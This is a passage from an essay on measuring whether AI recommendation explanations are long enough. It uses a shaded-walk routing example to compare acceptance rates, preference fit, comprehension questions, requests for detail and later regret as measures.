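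Asking for preferences in more detail would reduce the problem. Visitors could say how many extra minutes they would accept for a shaded walk, instead of ranking speed against shade. Accepting a route that adds more time than that would conflict more clearly with their stated preference. Researchers could also ask about preferences again after the choice. If a visitor's priorities have shifted and she can say what changed her mind, she was probably persuaded by information. If she still puts speed first but took the slow route, she probably overlooked something.

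Stating a preference could itself affect the choice, because people like to appear consistent. A delay between the two would help. Wood and colleagues, for example, waited a week or two between asking students about the environment and showing them arguments.

The explanations also have to include the information a visitor would need to decide against a recommendation. If a text gives only reasons for taking the river path, someone in smart shoes won't learn about the mud from it, whether it has 50 words or 500. Longer explanations would then raise acceptance both of recommendations that suit the visitor and of those that don't, and researchers might wrongly conclude that length stops people from noticing problems. A fair test would include both one-sided and balanced texts at each length. Palod and colleagues' results suggest that balance may matter more than length.

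### Three further measures

Comprehension questions test understanding directly. A researcher could ask visitors how much longer the river path takes, or when the high street would be the better choice. The questions should cover only facts that appear at every length, because otherwise some of the answers would be given only to people who read the longer explanations. A researcher could also ask a harder question, such as what the AI would recommend if the weather changed. Lukassen and colleagues gave language-model judges a similar task. They changed some of the data behind a forecast and asked whether the forecast would go up, go down or stay about the same. The judges were right 58% of the time with an explanation and 53% without, a difference that was not significant.

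Requests for more detail can suggest that an explanation was too short, but people don't always ask for the information they need. If 30% of visitors tap "tell me more" after 25 words and 5% do after 50, the 50-word version apparently covers most of what they would ask about. Some of the other 95% may still need more detail. A visitor who doesn't realize the path might be muddy won't ask about mud, and one in a hurry may not ask even if she has doubts.

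People may also avoid detail that would make a decision uncomfortable. The blog post *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026) describes an experiment by the economist Alex Chan in which participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans using an AI's predictions of who would default. They avoided looking into the AI's reasons when doing so might cause them moral discomfort. Choosing a walk rarely raises such worries, but deciding whom to hire or how to divide an inheritance might. If people seldom ask for more detail about those decisions, it could be because they want to avoid that discomfort.

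Later regret comes closest to Tintarev's definition because it concerns how people feel after trying what they chose. Visitors could predict on a seven-point scale how much they would enjoy the walk, then rate it at the museum. An explanation that oversells the path will make the predictions higher than the ratings. Researchers should look at the size of each person's error as well as the average difference. If one visitor predicts 6 and rates the walk 4, while another predicts 4 and rates it 6, the average difference is zero even though both predictions were off by 2 points.

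Regret is also an imperfect measure, because the visitor never walks the other route and can't say whether she would have liked it more. She may also talk herself into being pleased with her choice, or rain could spoil a well-chosen walk. Randomly assigning explanation lengths deals with the weather, because rain then affects readers of short and long explanations equally, but the visitor still doesn't know what the other route would have been like.

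### The case for measuring acceptance

Acceptance has practical advantages over all of these measures. It is a behavior rather than a self-report, and people's opinions of an explanation can be a poor guide to how they use it. The hospital staff who tested rota suggestions called the explanations useful but accepted no more suggestions because of them.

A designer choosing between 50-word and 500-word explanations can also observe acceptance, or something close to it, in ordinary use. A company can compare acceptance rates for the two lengths within days, across far more decisions than a laboratory study could collect. By contrast, measuring fit requires asking users about their preferences before they request a recommendation, and measuring regret requires contacting them again afterwards.

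Another argument for using acceptance to judge whether an explanation was sufficient is that it respects people's choices. When there is no right answer, a researcher who decides that someone should have refused a recommendation gives more weight to an earlier questionnaire answer, or to the researcher's own opinion, than to the person's choice.

These are good reasons to measure acceptance. It is the right measure when a company wants to know whether it can shorten its explanations without fewer people following its recommendations. A well-tested plateau in the acceptance rate would show that it can. But if the company assumes that a higher acceptance rate means a better explanation, it would choose the 50-word text over the 25-word one in the invented example, even though half the recommendations conflict with what people want.

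The argument from respect also assumes that people knew what they were choosing. A visitor who takes the path without learning about the mud has chosen without knowing how the two routes really differ. Companies can often check for this easily by counting returns to a shop, cancellations on a hotel site, or route app users who turn back halfway. If a longer explanation leaves acceptance unchanged but fewer people turn back, the shorter one left out something they needed to know.
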